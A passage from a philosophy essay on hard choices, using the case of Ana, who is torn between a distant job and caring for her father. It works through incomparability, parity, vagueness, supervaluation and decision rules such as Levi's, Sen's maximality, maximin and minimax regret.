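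Her behaviour may also not fit the view that she is only uncertain which option is better. Suppose she had precise estimates of how good each option was likely to be. If the estimates were equal, the extra £1,000 should decide her choice, even though she would still be unsure which option was really better, because the money is a gain either way. If they were unequal, she would already have a favourite. So someone who has no favourite, and who isn't swayed by a small bonus on either side, is not simply weighing precise estimates.

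### Incomparability

If going and staying are not equal and neither is better, we need another account of how they compare. The literature uses the word "incommensurability" inconsistently here. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, apply it to every such case, while Chang reserves it for things that cannot be measured in the same units. Things that lack a common unit can still be easy to rank. No unit measures both watching television and falling in love, for example, but few people would struggle to choose between them.

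Raz's account is the simplest. He holds that two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and that nothing more can be said about how they compare. He adds that refusing to make certain comparisons is part of what some relationships are. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, he thinks that someone willing to trade time with a spouse for money lacks part of what it is to be a spouse.

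Humeans can easily accept incomparability, since a person may value two things without having ranked them. Ana's standpoint would contain a partial ranking that doesn't rank work against family. She might even value this gap. If she thinks that anyone who puts a price on afternoons with her father misunderstands what they are, completing the ranking would go against her standpoint.

But the gap can't cover everything, because Ana does compare work with family when the difference is large, as with the slightly nicer office. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, also object on linguistic grounds. They argue that for every comparative in natural language, if two things can each be compared with themselves in some respect, then one is at least as good as the other in that respect, which rules out incomparability. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*,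 reply to those of their arguments that assume anything good is better than anything not good.

This dispute matters less to a Humean than to a realist. Even if the word "better" always implies a complete ranking, Ana's values may not determine one. In that case, one of her options is at least as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which.

### Parity

Chang thinks Raz gives up on comparison too early. The post could be made slightly worse, in one respect at a time, until it was a dull clerical job in a bad laboratory. Staying is clearly better than that job, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, the changes can be reversed one by one without losing comparability, so the original post is comparable with staying too. Since it is not better, worse or equal, there must be a fourth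 way for options to compare, which Chang calls parity, or being "on a par". Her own example starts with Mozart and Michelangelo and makes Michelangelo gradually less creative until he becomes the hopeless sculptor "Talentlessi".

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Many small steps can take us from comparable to incomparable although no single step seems to, just as losing many hairs can make a man bald. The objection seriously weakens the argument. Parity could still be the best description of Ana's options, but the chain of small changes doesn't show that it is.

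The label affects how a person may choose. In *Human in the Loop!*, which proposes AI systems that recognise such choices, Chang says that incomparability makes it permissible to flip a coin between options, but parity never does. When options are on a par, she thinks a person can instead create a new reason by committing to one of them.

A Humean can accept parity if it depends on a person's attitudes, but not if it holds between the options whatever anyone thinks of them. Ana's attitudes might put going and staying on a par. She may regard the two as being in the same league, and moving elsewhere for unrelated reasons as outside it. Her standpoint would then have no gap, because it would contain a definite comparison that ranks neither option above the other.

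Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition suits the Humean better. As Andersson and Herlitz report it, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. If "permissible" means "allowed by Ana's standpoint", then any open choice between two options is by definition a case of parity, and the Humean needs no new relation.

Chang means something stronger by parity, which she treats as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number cannot represent parity. Sets of admissible weightings don't contain this relation either, since on each weighting one option is better or the two are equal.

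### Vagueness

John Broome proposed in 1997 that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely are not, but for some colours in between it is unclear. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, each drawing the line in a different place. Broome calls these "sharpenings", and a claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

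On this proposal, "going is better than staying" is true for Ana on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. That weakens the small-improvement argument. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. If "better" is vague, the first and third premises are not definitely true, leaving only the claim that going and staying are not definitely equal.

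Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. In a row of possible posts, each slightly better than the last, Ana clearly should refuse the first and accept the last. If the posts in the middle were definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equal, the limits of that middle stretch would be unclear, because "better" is vague. At its upper limit, staying would definitely not be better than the post, but it would be unclear whether the post was better than staying.

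Under his "collapsing principle", if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is no better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The posts at the edge would then be definitely better than staying, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. So the middle stretch can't have blurred edges, and if its edges can't be perfectly sharp either, there is no such stretch.

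Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries but does not care how large they are beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that China is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely not large.

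Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker version, on which Y is either better than X or equal to it. Broome sees no independent reason to believe this version. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) constructs a model in which vagueness exists alongside several kinds of incommensurability. The collapsing argument therefore no longer excludes the rival accounts. However, the vagueness view does not need this argument. Elson defends the view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* on the grounds that it explains most of what is puzzling about these comparisons.

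Of the three accounts, vagueness fits the idea of several coherent resolutions most closely. Each resolution acts as a sharpening. Ana should go according to one and stay according to another, and whatever holds on all of them is definitely true. Her standpoint would be like a blurred picture of a ranking. Broome adds that the case for an option should grow gradually as the option improves, and the weights behave this way. The better microscope lowers the weight above which going beats staying from 0.5 to about 0.49.

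The accounts also disagree about which facts are missing. If going and staying are incomparable or on a par, it is a fact that going isn't better, but no fact settles which one Ana should choose. If "better" is vague, there is also no fact about whether going is better. The argument that nothing settles whether Ana should take the post is compatible with all three accounts.

Chang's chapter in the same collection raises two objections to the vagueness view. The first is that we can remove vagueness by stipulation, but not hard choices. If we decide to call a man with thinning hair bald, nothing is left to settle, but if Ana arbitrarily declares that going is better, she still doesn't know what to do. A Humean has a good answer, which is that the vagueness is in Ana's values and not only in a word. Declaring that going is better doesn't change what she values, so the question stays open.

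Chang's other objection is that people should be free to change their minds, even at some loss, without having made a mistake. Suppose Ana refuses the post in March, and in April accepts the same post at a lower salary. On Broome's view, she has definitely made a mistake. If the March post was better than staying, she was wrong to refuse it, and if it wasn't, she was wrong to accept the same post for less money in April.

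The Humean has to side with Broome as long as Ana's standpoint stays the same, because every coherent resolution makes one of her two choices wrong. But if she came to see her father differently between the two choices, she made them from different standpoints, and neither need be wrong. Many of the changes of direction that Chang wants to protect probably involve such a change in standpoint.

### Options that Ana has not thought of

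Ana could still be wrong to think she has finished deliberating. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models a person who improves a decision by describing her options in finer detail. It begins with an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. Dividing it seems to put the two in pure conflict until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly the rind.

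In the model, a person splits an action into two versions that she had not distinguished before. She doesn't yet know how good each will turn out to be. London and Mohseni assume that she thinks the versions might differ in value, and that the value she now gives the action equals the value she expects to give it after closer examination. Suppose the versions turn out to be worth *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and that taking the unexamined action would mean doing the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. The unexamined action is then worth the weighted average, *qu*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*<sub>2</sub>. Once she can tell the versions apart, she can pick the better one, which is worth more than this average if the two values differ. So she should expect to gain from distinguishing the versions if doing so takes no time, effort or money.

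They then apply the idea to conflicts between values, using a framework based on Isaac Levi's decision theory, which allows a person to leave the weights of her values unsettled. When one action is better by one value and worse by another, splitting it into different versions may reveal one that is at least as good as every alternative by both values and strictly better by one of them. She can choose that version whatever the right weights are.

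Ana has assumed that if she takes the post, she will go alone. Suppose her father could move with her. That might be better for her work than going alone, because she wouldn't have to fly home every month, and better for him than her staying, because the new city has a hospital that specialises in his illness. She could then accept the post without deciding how much her work matters compared with her father.

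According to the theorem, refinement has a positive probability of revealing an option that wins on every value, provided that the person already gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which one exists. London and Mohseni call this condition mild because it fails only if she is certain that no such option exists. They are right that few people can be certain of this at the outset, but the condition assumes most of what the theorem concludes, and a positive probability can be tiny. If Ana's father refuses to leave his house, splitting "going" into finer versions gives her more options but leaves the conflict unchanged. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement can end this way.

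In another respect, the theorem understates what refinement can do. It counts only options that win on every value, but Ana needs only an option that wins on every *admissible* weighting. Splitting the year wins on neither value, but it was best throughout the narrow range of weights considered earlier. Someone who listed only "go" and "stay" would have wrongly called that choice open.

Nobody has measured how many apparently open choices would disappear after a better search for options, and the theorem doesn't give an estimate. But it suggests that people should be suspicious of any dilemma with just two options, especially if someone else wrote the list. London and Mohseni prove that if each refinement costs the same and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, a person should keep searching only while the next gain is worth at least its cost. Ana could reasonably stop searching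 because the employer is waiting for an answer, even if there is a better option still to be found.

Even a successful search would not uncover a hidden fact about whether going alone is better than staying. If her father agrees to move, Ana no longer has to make that comparison, but it remains as unsettled as before.

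## What a person has reason to do when the resolutions disagree

If no fact settles whether Ana should go or stay, she may seem to have no reason to do either. That would be strange, since her trouble is that she cares about both. But Yair Levy argued in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (2019) that Street's theory leads to this result in at least some conflicts.

### Soup or salad

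In Levy's example, you judge that you ought to eat something, and the café has soup and salad. You judge that, all things considered, you ought to order the soup rather than the salad, and also that, all things considered, you ought to order the salad rather than the soup. You hold both judgments at once, rather than trying out each before making up your mind, and you know you can't have both dishes.

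The objection then runs:

1. On Street's theory, a person has a reason only if her own judgments supply it.
2. Judging has rules, and someone who knowingly breaks them isn't really judging.
3. You are knowingly breaking them, so neither of your "judgments" about the two dishes is genuine.
4. So neither supplies a reason, and you have no reason to order the soup and no reason to order the salad.

Suppose both dishes are tasty, filling and cheap. Most people would say that you have some reason to order each, and that your only mistake is thinking both reasons are conclusive. But on Street's theory, the soup's low price is a reason for you to order it only if your judgments make it one, and Levy stipulates that you don't take such features to be reasons.

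The depth rule doesn't help, because you hold both judgments weakly and neither has much to do with your other values. One might reply that anyone who judges she ought to order the soup also implicitly judges that she has *some* reason to order it. Levy is willing to grant this for genuine judgments, but a judgment that isn't genuine has no such implication.

### Deriving reasons from the need for lunch

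You still have one judgment that the conflict doesn't affect, which is that you ought to have lunch. Levy considers several ways to derive reasons for the two dishes from that judgment.

Under Street's rule, if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the *necessary* means to it. Neither dish is necessary, since you could order the other, but each is sufficient. So perhaps a person who ought to achieve some end has a reason to take any sufficient means to it. Some philosophers object that killing yourself would also end your hunger, and you seem to have no reason at all to do that. Defenders reply that you do have a reason, but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it.

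Levy thinks a constructivist can't use this defence. Many people judge that they have no reason at all to kill themselves, and this judgment may be among their deepest. If it is, then on Street's theory it should override any shallower judgment that conflicts with it. But under the proposed principle, a very weak reason derived from wanting lunch would defeat it. The judgment can't always be read as denying only weighty reasons, because Broome, who supplied the example, explicitly rejects the principle and so means that he has no reason at all.

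The principle could include an exception, so that a person has a reason to take a sufficient means unless she judges that she has none. Levy replies that the same exception should then apply to necessary means, since Levy sees no principled ground for treating the two kinds differently. The traveller to Rome, who hasn't realised that she needs to fly, may well judge that she has no reason to board a plane. The exception would then imply that she has no reason to get to Rome at once either.

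The exception seems defensible for sufficient means, as long as the person doesn't reject all of them. Someone who rejects one sufficient means to an end can use another, whereas someone who rejects the only means can't achieve the end. This is why, on Street's view, a person who knowingly rejects the only means doesn't really hold the end. Rejecting one sufficient means casts no such doubt. For example, dying would end your hunger, but you can refuse to die and still want to stop being hungry.

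The other repair starts from a reason to do one thing or another. Ordering the soup or the salad *is* necessary if you are to have lunch at this café, so by Street's own rule you have a reason to order one or the other. Perhaps anyone who ought to do one of two things has some reason to do each. Levy's counterexample is someone who judges that, to get rid of her hunger, she ought to have lunch or kill herself. It shouldn't follow that she has a reason to kill herself. The exception, if sound, would block this inference too.

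A constructivist could also accept the conclusion and try to make it seem less odd. Street does this with people whose values are bizarre but perfectly coherent. She thinks that once we imagine such a person in detail, it seems less wrong to say that they should do what they value. Levy doubts that this works in the lunch case, because there you are confused and need guidance, and telling you to go ahead and eat nothing would be no use. It also doesn't matter that hardly anyone is ever in this state, because Street herself says that a theory of value has to handle hypothetical cases.

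### Reasons and verdicts

Levy's case is rare because he has to stipulate that you judge you ought to order the soup but don't take anything about the soup to count in its favor. People who are torn are usually in the opposite position. They can list what counts in favor of each option but haven't reached a verdict.

You can consistently judge that you have a reason to choose each of two options, even though you can't consistently reach the verdict that each is the one to choose. Suppose you take the soup's warmth as a reason to order it and the salad's freshness as a reason to order that. These are different facts, so you haven't broken Street's rule against taking the same thing to be both a reason and not a reason. Both judgments are genuine, and they give you the two modest reasons most people would say you have.

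Ana is in this position. If she held both her verdicts at once, in full awareness, Levy's argument would disqualify them. But she would still value her work and her father's company, so she would still have a reason on each side, in Schwartz and Velasco's weak sense.

The distinction also limits one of Greif's arguments. He says that without the depth rule, only a further judgment about the right order of consideration could fix a person's reasons, and people seldom think about such things. He concludes that if they have no such judgment, then on Street's theory they have no reasons at all. But in the case of Joe, the smoker, concern for health and enjoyment of smoking exclude each other only if each is a demand. Joe can consistently judge that his health is a reason to stop and that his pleasure is a reason to go on. He keeps both reasons whichever he considers first, and the order affects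 only his verdict.

So Levy's objection doesn't show that people like Ana have no reasons. Unless the repair from sufficient means works, the objection may still succeed against someone who fits his description exactly, with two verdicts and nothing supporting them. For everyone else, the remaining difficulty is about verdicts.

### What every resolution supports

Resolutions that disagree about one question may agree about many others. Broome's test for vague claims identifies where they agree by counting a claim as definitely (or determinately) true if it is true on every sharpening. Under the general method, which philosophers call supervaluation, a claim is determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

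In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) considers how to act when the method gives no determinate answer. In one of his examples, you can take a bag of goods to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people. Even if you know exactly how much good the bag would do in each place, there may be no fact about how much extra art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. If there isn't, it is indeterminate which charity you ought to choose.

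Ana's sharpenings are her admissible coherent resolutions, and a conclusion that holds under all of them is an agreed verdict. For example, she repays her sister under both of her largest consistent subsets. Weightings give further agreed verdicts, which are easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose we give each of Ana's options two scores out of ten, one for how well it serves her work and one for how well it serves her father. The post now gets a few points for her father, since she could phone and visit, and splitting the year scores slightly lower than it did in the earlier calculations. Let the weight on work, *w*, range from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on her father.

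| Option | Work | Father | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Slightly better post | 9.5 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.25 | 6.9 |
| Staying | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Splitting the year | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On every weighting, the better post beats the original by between 0.2 and 0.3 points, and "neither" comes last. Because these verdicts are agreed, Ana shouldn't take the original post if the employer offers her both, and she shouldn't give up both her work and her father to escape a painful choice. But the better post beats staying only when *w* is above 0.48, so the improvement doesn't settle whether she should take it or stay.

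Now suppose the better post isn't on offer. The original post totals 3 + 6*w* and staying totals 9 − 6*w*, so the post comes first when *w* is above 0.5, staying does when it is below, and they tie at exactly 0.5. It is therefore determinately true that the post or staying comes first, but it isn't determinately true of either option that it comes first.

Ordinary vagueness works the same way. A patch of colour can be definitely either red or orange without being definitely red or definitely orange, even though we expect that if one of two claims is true, there is a fact about which. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. If being true means being true on every sharpening, then "the post comes first" is neither true nor false, and if it means being true on at least one, the claim is both. Williams prefers a third description, on which exactly one sharpening is correct but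 it is indeterminate which. On all three descriptions, it is indeterminate which option comes first for Ana.

Splitting the year never scores highest, because the higher of the other two totals is always at least 6. But neither alternative beats it on every weighting. The post scores lower than the split year when *w* is less than about 0.47, and staying scores lower when *w* is more than about 0.53. If Ana compared the split year with each alternative separately, she would find that neither clearly beat it, and might conclude that it could be the best choice. She has to compare it with both at once to see that it isn't.

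By the same method, it is determinately true that she has both a reason to go and a reason to stay, because her work and her father each get a weight of at least 0.4 on every admissible weighting.

All of this is an idealisation. Nobody can measure a father's company as nine out of ten, and Ana's standpoint still doesn't require her to add up scores. She could reach some of the verdicts without them, though. "Neither" loses because it is worse than every other option for both her work and her father. The better post beats the original because it is better for her work and no worse for her father.

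The verdict against splitting the year is much more fragile. If splitting's scores rose from 5.8 to 6.1, it would come first for weights between about 0.48 and 0.52. It would be foolish to reject a compromise over such a small difference in made-up scores.

### All the resolutions or only one

Ana can use the agreed verdicts to rule options out, but she also wants to know whether she *may* take the post. We can call an option permissible on a weighting if no other option beats it on that weighting. A strict rule would allow her to choose only options that are permissible on every admissible weighting. A laxer rule would allow any option that is permissible on at least one.

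When the original post is the only one on offer, the strict rule permits none of the options. The post fails when *w* is below 0.5, staying fails when *w* is above 0.5, and splitting the year and "neither" fail at every value of *w*. The laxer rule permits the post and staying, but not the other two.

Williams defends a version of the laxer rule, under which you may do anything that is not determinately impermissible. One of his arguments is that advice must be possible to follow. Ana can follow "do either", but if the strict rule forbids every option, she breaks it whatever she does.

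He also argues that to condemn Ana afterwards for going, a critic has to hold that staying was better. Whether it was better has no determinate answer, so nobody who stays neutral on that question can fairly condemn her. This seems right about blame, but it helps Ana less beforehand, because knowing that no neutral person could blame her for going doesn't give her a reason to go.

The laxer rule also sometimes seems to permit too much. In another of Williams's examples, you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a blue-green fork. Bringing the spoon definitely keeps the promise, while bringing the fork keeps it only on some ways of making "blue" precise. The rule permits both, though you should obviously bring the spoon. Williams replies that bringing the fork is permissible but that a good agent would avoid it, because it is an unreliable way of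 doing the right thing. That is sensible, but it means a person needs to know more than what is permissible. Ana has no equivalent of the spoon, since nothing in her table comes first on every weighting. If such an option turned up, she would do well to take it.

We might count the resolutions instead of asking for all of them or only one. Some philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees, and one way to measure a claim's degree of truth is by the percentage of sharpenings on which it is true. Williams suggests that someone who accepts this should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. This gives the right answer about the spoon, and he rates it above the other departures from standard logic he considers.

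But the percentages depend on how we measure the range. If the better post is available, it comes first when *w* is between 0.48 and 0.6, which is 60% of the range. We could describe the same weightings by the ratio of the weight on work to the weight on her father, which runs from two-thirds to one and a half. The better post then comes first on about 69% of the range. If we invert the ratio, it comes first on exactly half. Nothing in Ana's standpoint makes one of these measures the right one, so a preference for the post based on these percentages could result merely from our choice of measure.

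### How much the resolutions share

If the resolutions agreed on most of what a person cares about, a few disagreements would do little damage to the idea that her own values determine what she should value. Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *On the limits of idealized values*, after raising worries about the order and method of reflection. He points out that many useful concepts are vague, and that some people really are bald even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald.

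A person can imagine all the people they might become by reflecting in different ways. These possible selves might disagree about a great deal, but it seems unlikely that many of them would devote themselves to maximising helium or eating as many bricks as possible. So it would be a mistake for the person to spend their resources on bricks, even if none of these selves has the final say about their values. This kind of agreement can also extend to procedures. People who can't decide how to vote on something may still all reject a method that would make everyone lose horribly.

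Carlsmith also suggests that he might reasonably defer to almost any of these possible selves, because each may create a world that is better, by his present standards, than the one he would create without further reflection. If so, Ana can start reflecting without knowing which way of reflecting is best, as long as she avoids the bad ones.

This is a good reason not to abandon the theory over a few open choices, but agreement about eating bricks isn't much help to Ana, who was never tempted to eat any. Tolerance is more attractive if the resolutions also agree about things she might get wrong, such as whether to repay her sister or whether to give up everything and move away. There is some encouragement in Freivogel's simulations, where a single set of starting commitments almost never left every sentence open. But nobody has measured how much of an actual person's life the agreed verdicts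 would cover.

Carlsmith's consensus is also looser than supervaluation requires. He allows that a few of his possible selves might disagree with the majority, whereas under supervaluation a single dissenting resolution prevents an agreed verdict. When he says that eating bricks would be a mistake, he appeals only to selves that are "remotely plausible". Whether the resolutions agree therefore depends heavily on which ones count as admissible.

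### Where the admissible range ends

The table rests on the assumption that only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are admissible. Ana's judgments may well exclude a weight of 0.1 on her work and allow a weight of 0.5, but it is hard to believe that they allow 0.4 and exclude 0.399. Williams mentions similar sequences in ethics, including one about how much blood you can take from a person without acting wrongly. Taking one drop may be harmless and taking all of the person's blood is clearly wrong, but no single drop seems to make the difference.

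A Humean has particular reason to worry about this. It seemed implausible that Ana's memories, feelings and plans could fix the weight on her work at exactly 0.53, and it is no more plausible that they fix the ends of a range at exactly 0.4 and 0.6. If the range has no sharp ends, "admissible" is vague, and so is "determinately true". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

Not knowing where the range ends matters more for some conclusions than for others. Ana can rely on three conclusions wherever it ends. "Neither" comes last at every weight from 0 to 1. The better post beats the original as long as her work has any weight. With these scores, if the better post isn't available, either the original post or staying comes first at every weight.

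Other verdicts depend more on the exact limits of the admissible range for *w*. Suppose the employer offers to pay for frequent flights home, which raises the original post's score for her father from 3 to 5.5. Going now then beats staying whenever *w* is above about 0.37. If the admissible range starts at 0.4, it is an agreed verdict that she should go, but if it starts at 0.35, her choice is still open. If it is indeterminate where the range starts, it may also be indeterminate whether her choice is open.

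One response is to apply the method a second time, relying on a verdict only if it is an agreed verdict under every reasonable way of drawing the range. But "reasonable" is also vague, so it is unclear which ways of drawing the range to include. A third application would not remove this problem, and each further application may leave Ana with fewer verdicts to rely on.

She can do better by asking how far the range would have to move before a verdict failed. The verdict against "neither" would survive any shift. With the paid flights, the verdict would fail if the lower end of the range moved from 0.4 to just below 0.37. Before she treats that verdict as settled, she should re-examine the judgments she used to exclude the lower weights. Perhaps she rejected them because she would never give up her career to spare her father one lonely afternoon. That judgment rules out giving her work almost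 no weight, but it hardly helps her decide between 0.36 and 0.4.

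## Rules for choosing without a settled ranking

Agreed verdicts rule out some of Ana's options but leave more than one, and the employer wants an answer. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when an option has a range of scores and no single correct one. They developed these rules mainly for people who are unsure of probabilities, but a person can also use them when the weights of her values are unsettled.

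For now, the slightly better post is not on offer, so Ana can take the original post, stay, split the year or do neither. Her scores are the same as in the earlier table, and *w*, the weight on her work, can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Four rules

Isaac Levi's rule starts from the laxer test of permissibility, which allows an option if nothing else scores higher on at least one admissible weighting. The post and staying both pass, but the split year fails because it never comes first. Levi then adds a second step. As Williams (2014) describes it in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, the person chooses the option with the highest worst score from those that pass. This doesn't help Ana, because the post and staying both have a worst score of 5.4.

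Amartya Sen's rule is more permissive. It excludes an option only if a single rival scores higher on every admissible weighting. Levi's rule excludes the split year because on each weighting some option beats it, but Sen's rule allows it because no single option beats it on all of them. *Should you go with your best guess?* applies Sen's idea to unsettled beliefs and calls it "maximality". At least one option on any finite list passes, so Ana can choose reasonably without a complete ranking. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that arguments like the one about the extra £1,000 need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

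A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst score is highest. That is the split year, whose worst score is 5.8, compared with 5.4 for both the post and staying.

The last rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a given weighting is how far it falls short of the best option available. At *w* = 0.4, staying scores 6.6 and the post 5.4, so the post's regret is 1.2. Staying has the same regret at *w* = 0.6. The split year's regret is never more than 0.8, so it is also the choice under this rule.

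Now suppose the employer offers the slightly better post as well.

| Rule | Without the better post | With the better post |
|---|---|---|
| Best on some weighting (Levi's first step) | Post or staying | Better post or staying |
| No single rival better on every weighting (Sen) | Post, staying or splitting the year | Better post, staying or splitting the year |
| Highest worst score | Splitting the year (5.8) | Splitting the year (5.8) |
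| Smallest largest regret | Splitting the year (0.8) | Better post (1.0) |

The regret rule's choice changes because the better post raises the top score at *w* = 0.6 from 6.6 to 6.9. This raises the split year's largest regret from 0.8 to 1.1, above the better post's 1.0.

Levi's second step now selects the better post too, since its worst score is 5.6, compared with 5.4 for staying. Any improvement to the post, however small, would have been enough. Exact ties behave this way, but the small-improvement argument was meant to show that Ana's options are not tied. Levi could reply that the second step is only a rule for choosing and doesn't imply that going is better.

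### Choosing between the rules

Levi's first step and Sen's rule compare options only within the same weighting. The other two rules also assume that a point on one weighting is worth the same as a point on another. If we added one point to every option's total whenever *w* is below 0.5, the options would keep their order on every weighting, but the post would now have the highest worst score. The regret rule would still make the same choice, since it uses only the gaps between options. But if we doubled those gaps wherever *w* is above 0.5, it would select the post too. It is hard to see what in Ana's standpoint could make one of these scales correct.

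Under the regret rule, Ana's choice also depends oddly on which options are available. If she could choose only between the post and the split year, the post's largest regret would be 0.4 and the split year's 0.8, so she should take the post. If she could choose only between staying and the split year, she should stay, for the same reason. Yet when all three are available, she should split the year. A defender can say that what she has to regret does depend on what she could have had. Still, it would be strange for Ana to tell the employer that she would take the post if she couldn't stay at home, but that because she can, she will split the year.

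The case for splitting the year also depends on how wide the admissible range is. If *w* could only be between 0.48 and 0.52, the post and staying would both beat the split year on every weighting, and no rule would allow the split year. Levi's first step would still allow both the post and staying.

Ana might be able to choose a rule based on her values. If she could never forgive herself for badly neglecting her work or her father, she has a reason to compare the options by their worst scores. If she despises half-measures, Levi's rule suits her better. Williams suggests that the permissive rule may fully determine which choices are permissible, and that stricter rules may describe other qualities of a choice. Levi's second step, for example, might describe what a person has to do to avoid being reckless.

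But Ana may have no settled attitude to caution, or she may be as torn about it as she is about the post. If so, different coherent resolutions of her values will include different rules, and the choice of rule is open too. She can't settle it by applying one of the four rules, since she would first have to decide which one to use. Still, none of the rules allows "neither", and none allows the original post once the better one is available.

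### Alpha and the Cabinet

Williams develops the permissive rule using a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, which disrupts him so badly that there is no fact about whether he survives. Someone called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Before he goes in, a broker offers Alpha a deal in which he pays about $100 now and Omega later receives thousands. Alpha cares only about himself. If he will be Omega, the deal is a bargain, and if he won't be, he would rather spend the money on a party. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

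| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average the columns. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But Alpha already knows all the facts and isn't waiting to learn which column is correct, and Williams sees no obvious way to combine them. Under the rule Williams calls Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson, Alpha may do anything that is best in at least one column. So he may invest or reject, just as Ana may take the post or stay.

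Caprice also allows Alpha to follow a rigid policy, such as always rejecting. Williams wants a theory on which people in Alpha's position choose differently on different occasions, so he adds a rule called Randomize. Under Randomize, Alpha chooses arbitrarily, and the chance of each option equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. For Ana, as we saw, that share depends on how we measure the range of weights.

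Choosing arbitrarily is different from tossing a coin. For Ana, a coin toss between the post and staying has an average score of 6.0 on every weighting. The better of the two options always scores at least that much, and scores more unless *w* is exactly 0.5. Williams's theory rules out the coin in Alpha's case because it is best in neither column. This is puzzling, as Williams admits, since an arbitrary choice can have the same chances of the same outcomes. The coin's average score is also higher than the split year's 5.8 on every weighting, so if Ana accepted the coin as an option and judged it by its average, none of the four rules would allow her to split the year. She might reasonably refuse to judge it that way, because she would have to live with one result or the other, not the average.

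Williams's theory generally rules out compromises. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, and doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap but mediocre one, or none. If the patient is alive, the excellent treatment is best. If the patient is dead, no treatment is best because it saves money. The mediocre treatment is best on neither view, so the theory forbids it. That is plausible here, because the mediocre treatment makes sense only as a hedge. But splitting the year is more than a hedge, because it would give Ana some of each thing she values.

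### Swapping down

The permissive rules can allow a series of choices that leaves a person worse off than when she started. Suppose Ana has accepted the slightly better post. Levi's first step and Sen's rule both allow her to swap it for staying, because staying is best on some weightings. A month later, the employer has filled the better post but still has the ordinary one, and both allow her to swap staying for that. She now has a post that is worse, on every admissible weighting, than the one she gave up.

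On every weighting, at least one of the swaps was a mistake. If *w* is below 0.48, she was right to give up the better post but wrong to accept the ordinary one. If *w* is above 0.5, she was wrong to give up the better post. If *w* is between 0.48 and 0.5, both swaps were wrong. So she has definitely made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which swap was the mistake.

The worst-score rule would have stopped her at the first swap. Because it puts all the options in a single order, it never leads anyone through swaps to an option worse than one they could have had. The regret rule would also have stopped her, but it can lead to such a loss when an offer is unexpected. Given a choice between the original post, staying and the split year, Ana would split the year under this rule. If the employer then unexpectedly offered to exchange the split year for the post at a slightly lower salary,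 she would accept, although she could have had the post at full salary to begin with.

In a similar case that Williams discusses, Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the contract. Cancelling is best if Alpha isn't Omega, so Caprice allows it. But investing and then cancelling is worse for Alpha than rejecting the deal at the start, whoever Omega is, because he loses half of his party money. Williams concludes that Caprice should apply to whole sequences of choices, but nobody can plan for every possible offer.

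He therefore proposes that a person keep a running score. It starts with all the sharpenings, and each time she acts, she crosses off those on which the act was not permissible. Each later choice has to be best on at least one remaining sharpening. When Ana gives up the better post to stay, she crosses off every weight above 0.48. The ordinary post beats staying only when *w* is above 0.5, so she has to refuse it, which avoids the loss.

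Adam Elga found a problem with this. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before deciding, which seems like free money. If Alpha knows that he will then choose arbitrarily, with even chances, waiting is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. But investing at once is better in the first case (+100) and rejecting at once is better in the second (−90), so Caprice rules out waiting.

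Williams's most ambitious answer is that Alpha should assume he will act rationally later. After waiting, it is rational for him to invest if he is Omega and to reject if he isn't. Waiting is then worth +101 or −89 respectively, the best result in each case. Williams thinks this works only if Alpha's choice does more than add to a running score. When Alpha invests, he decides without any grounds that he is Omega, and he carries that belief into later decisions.

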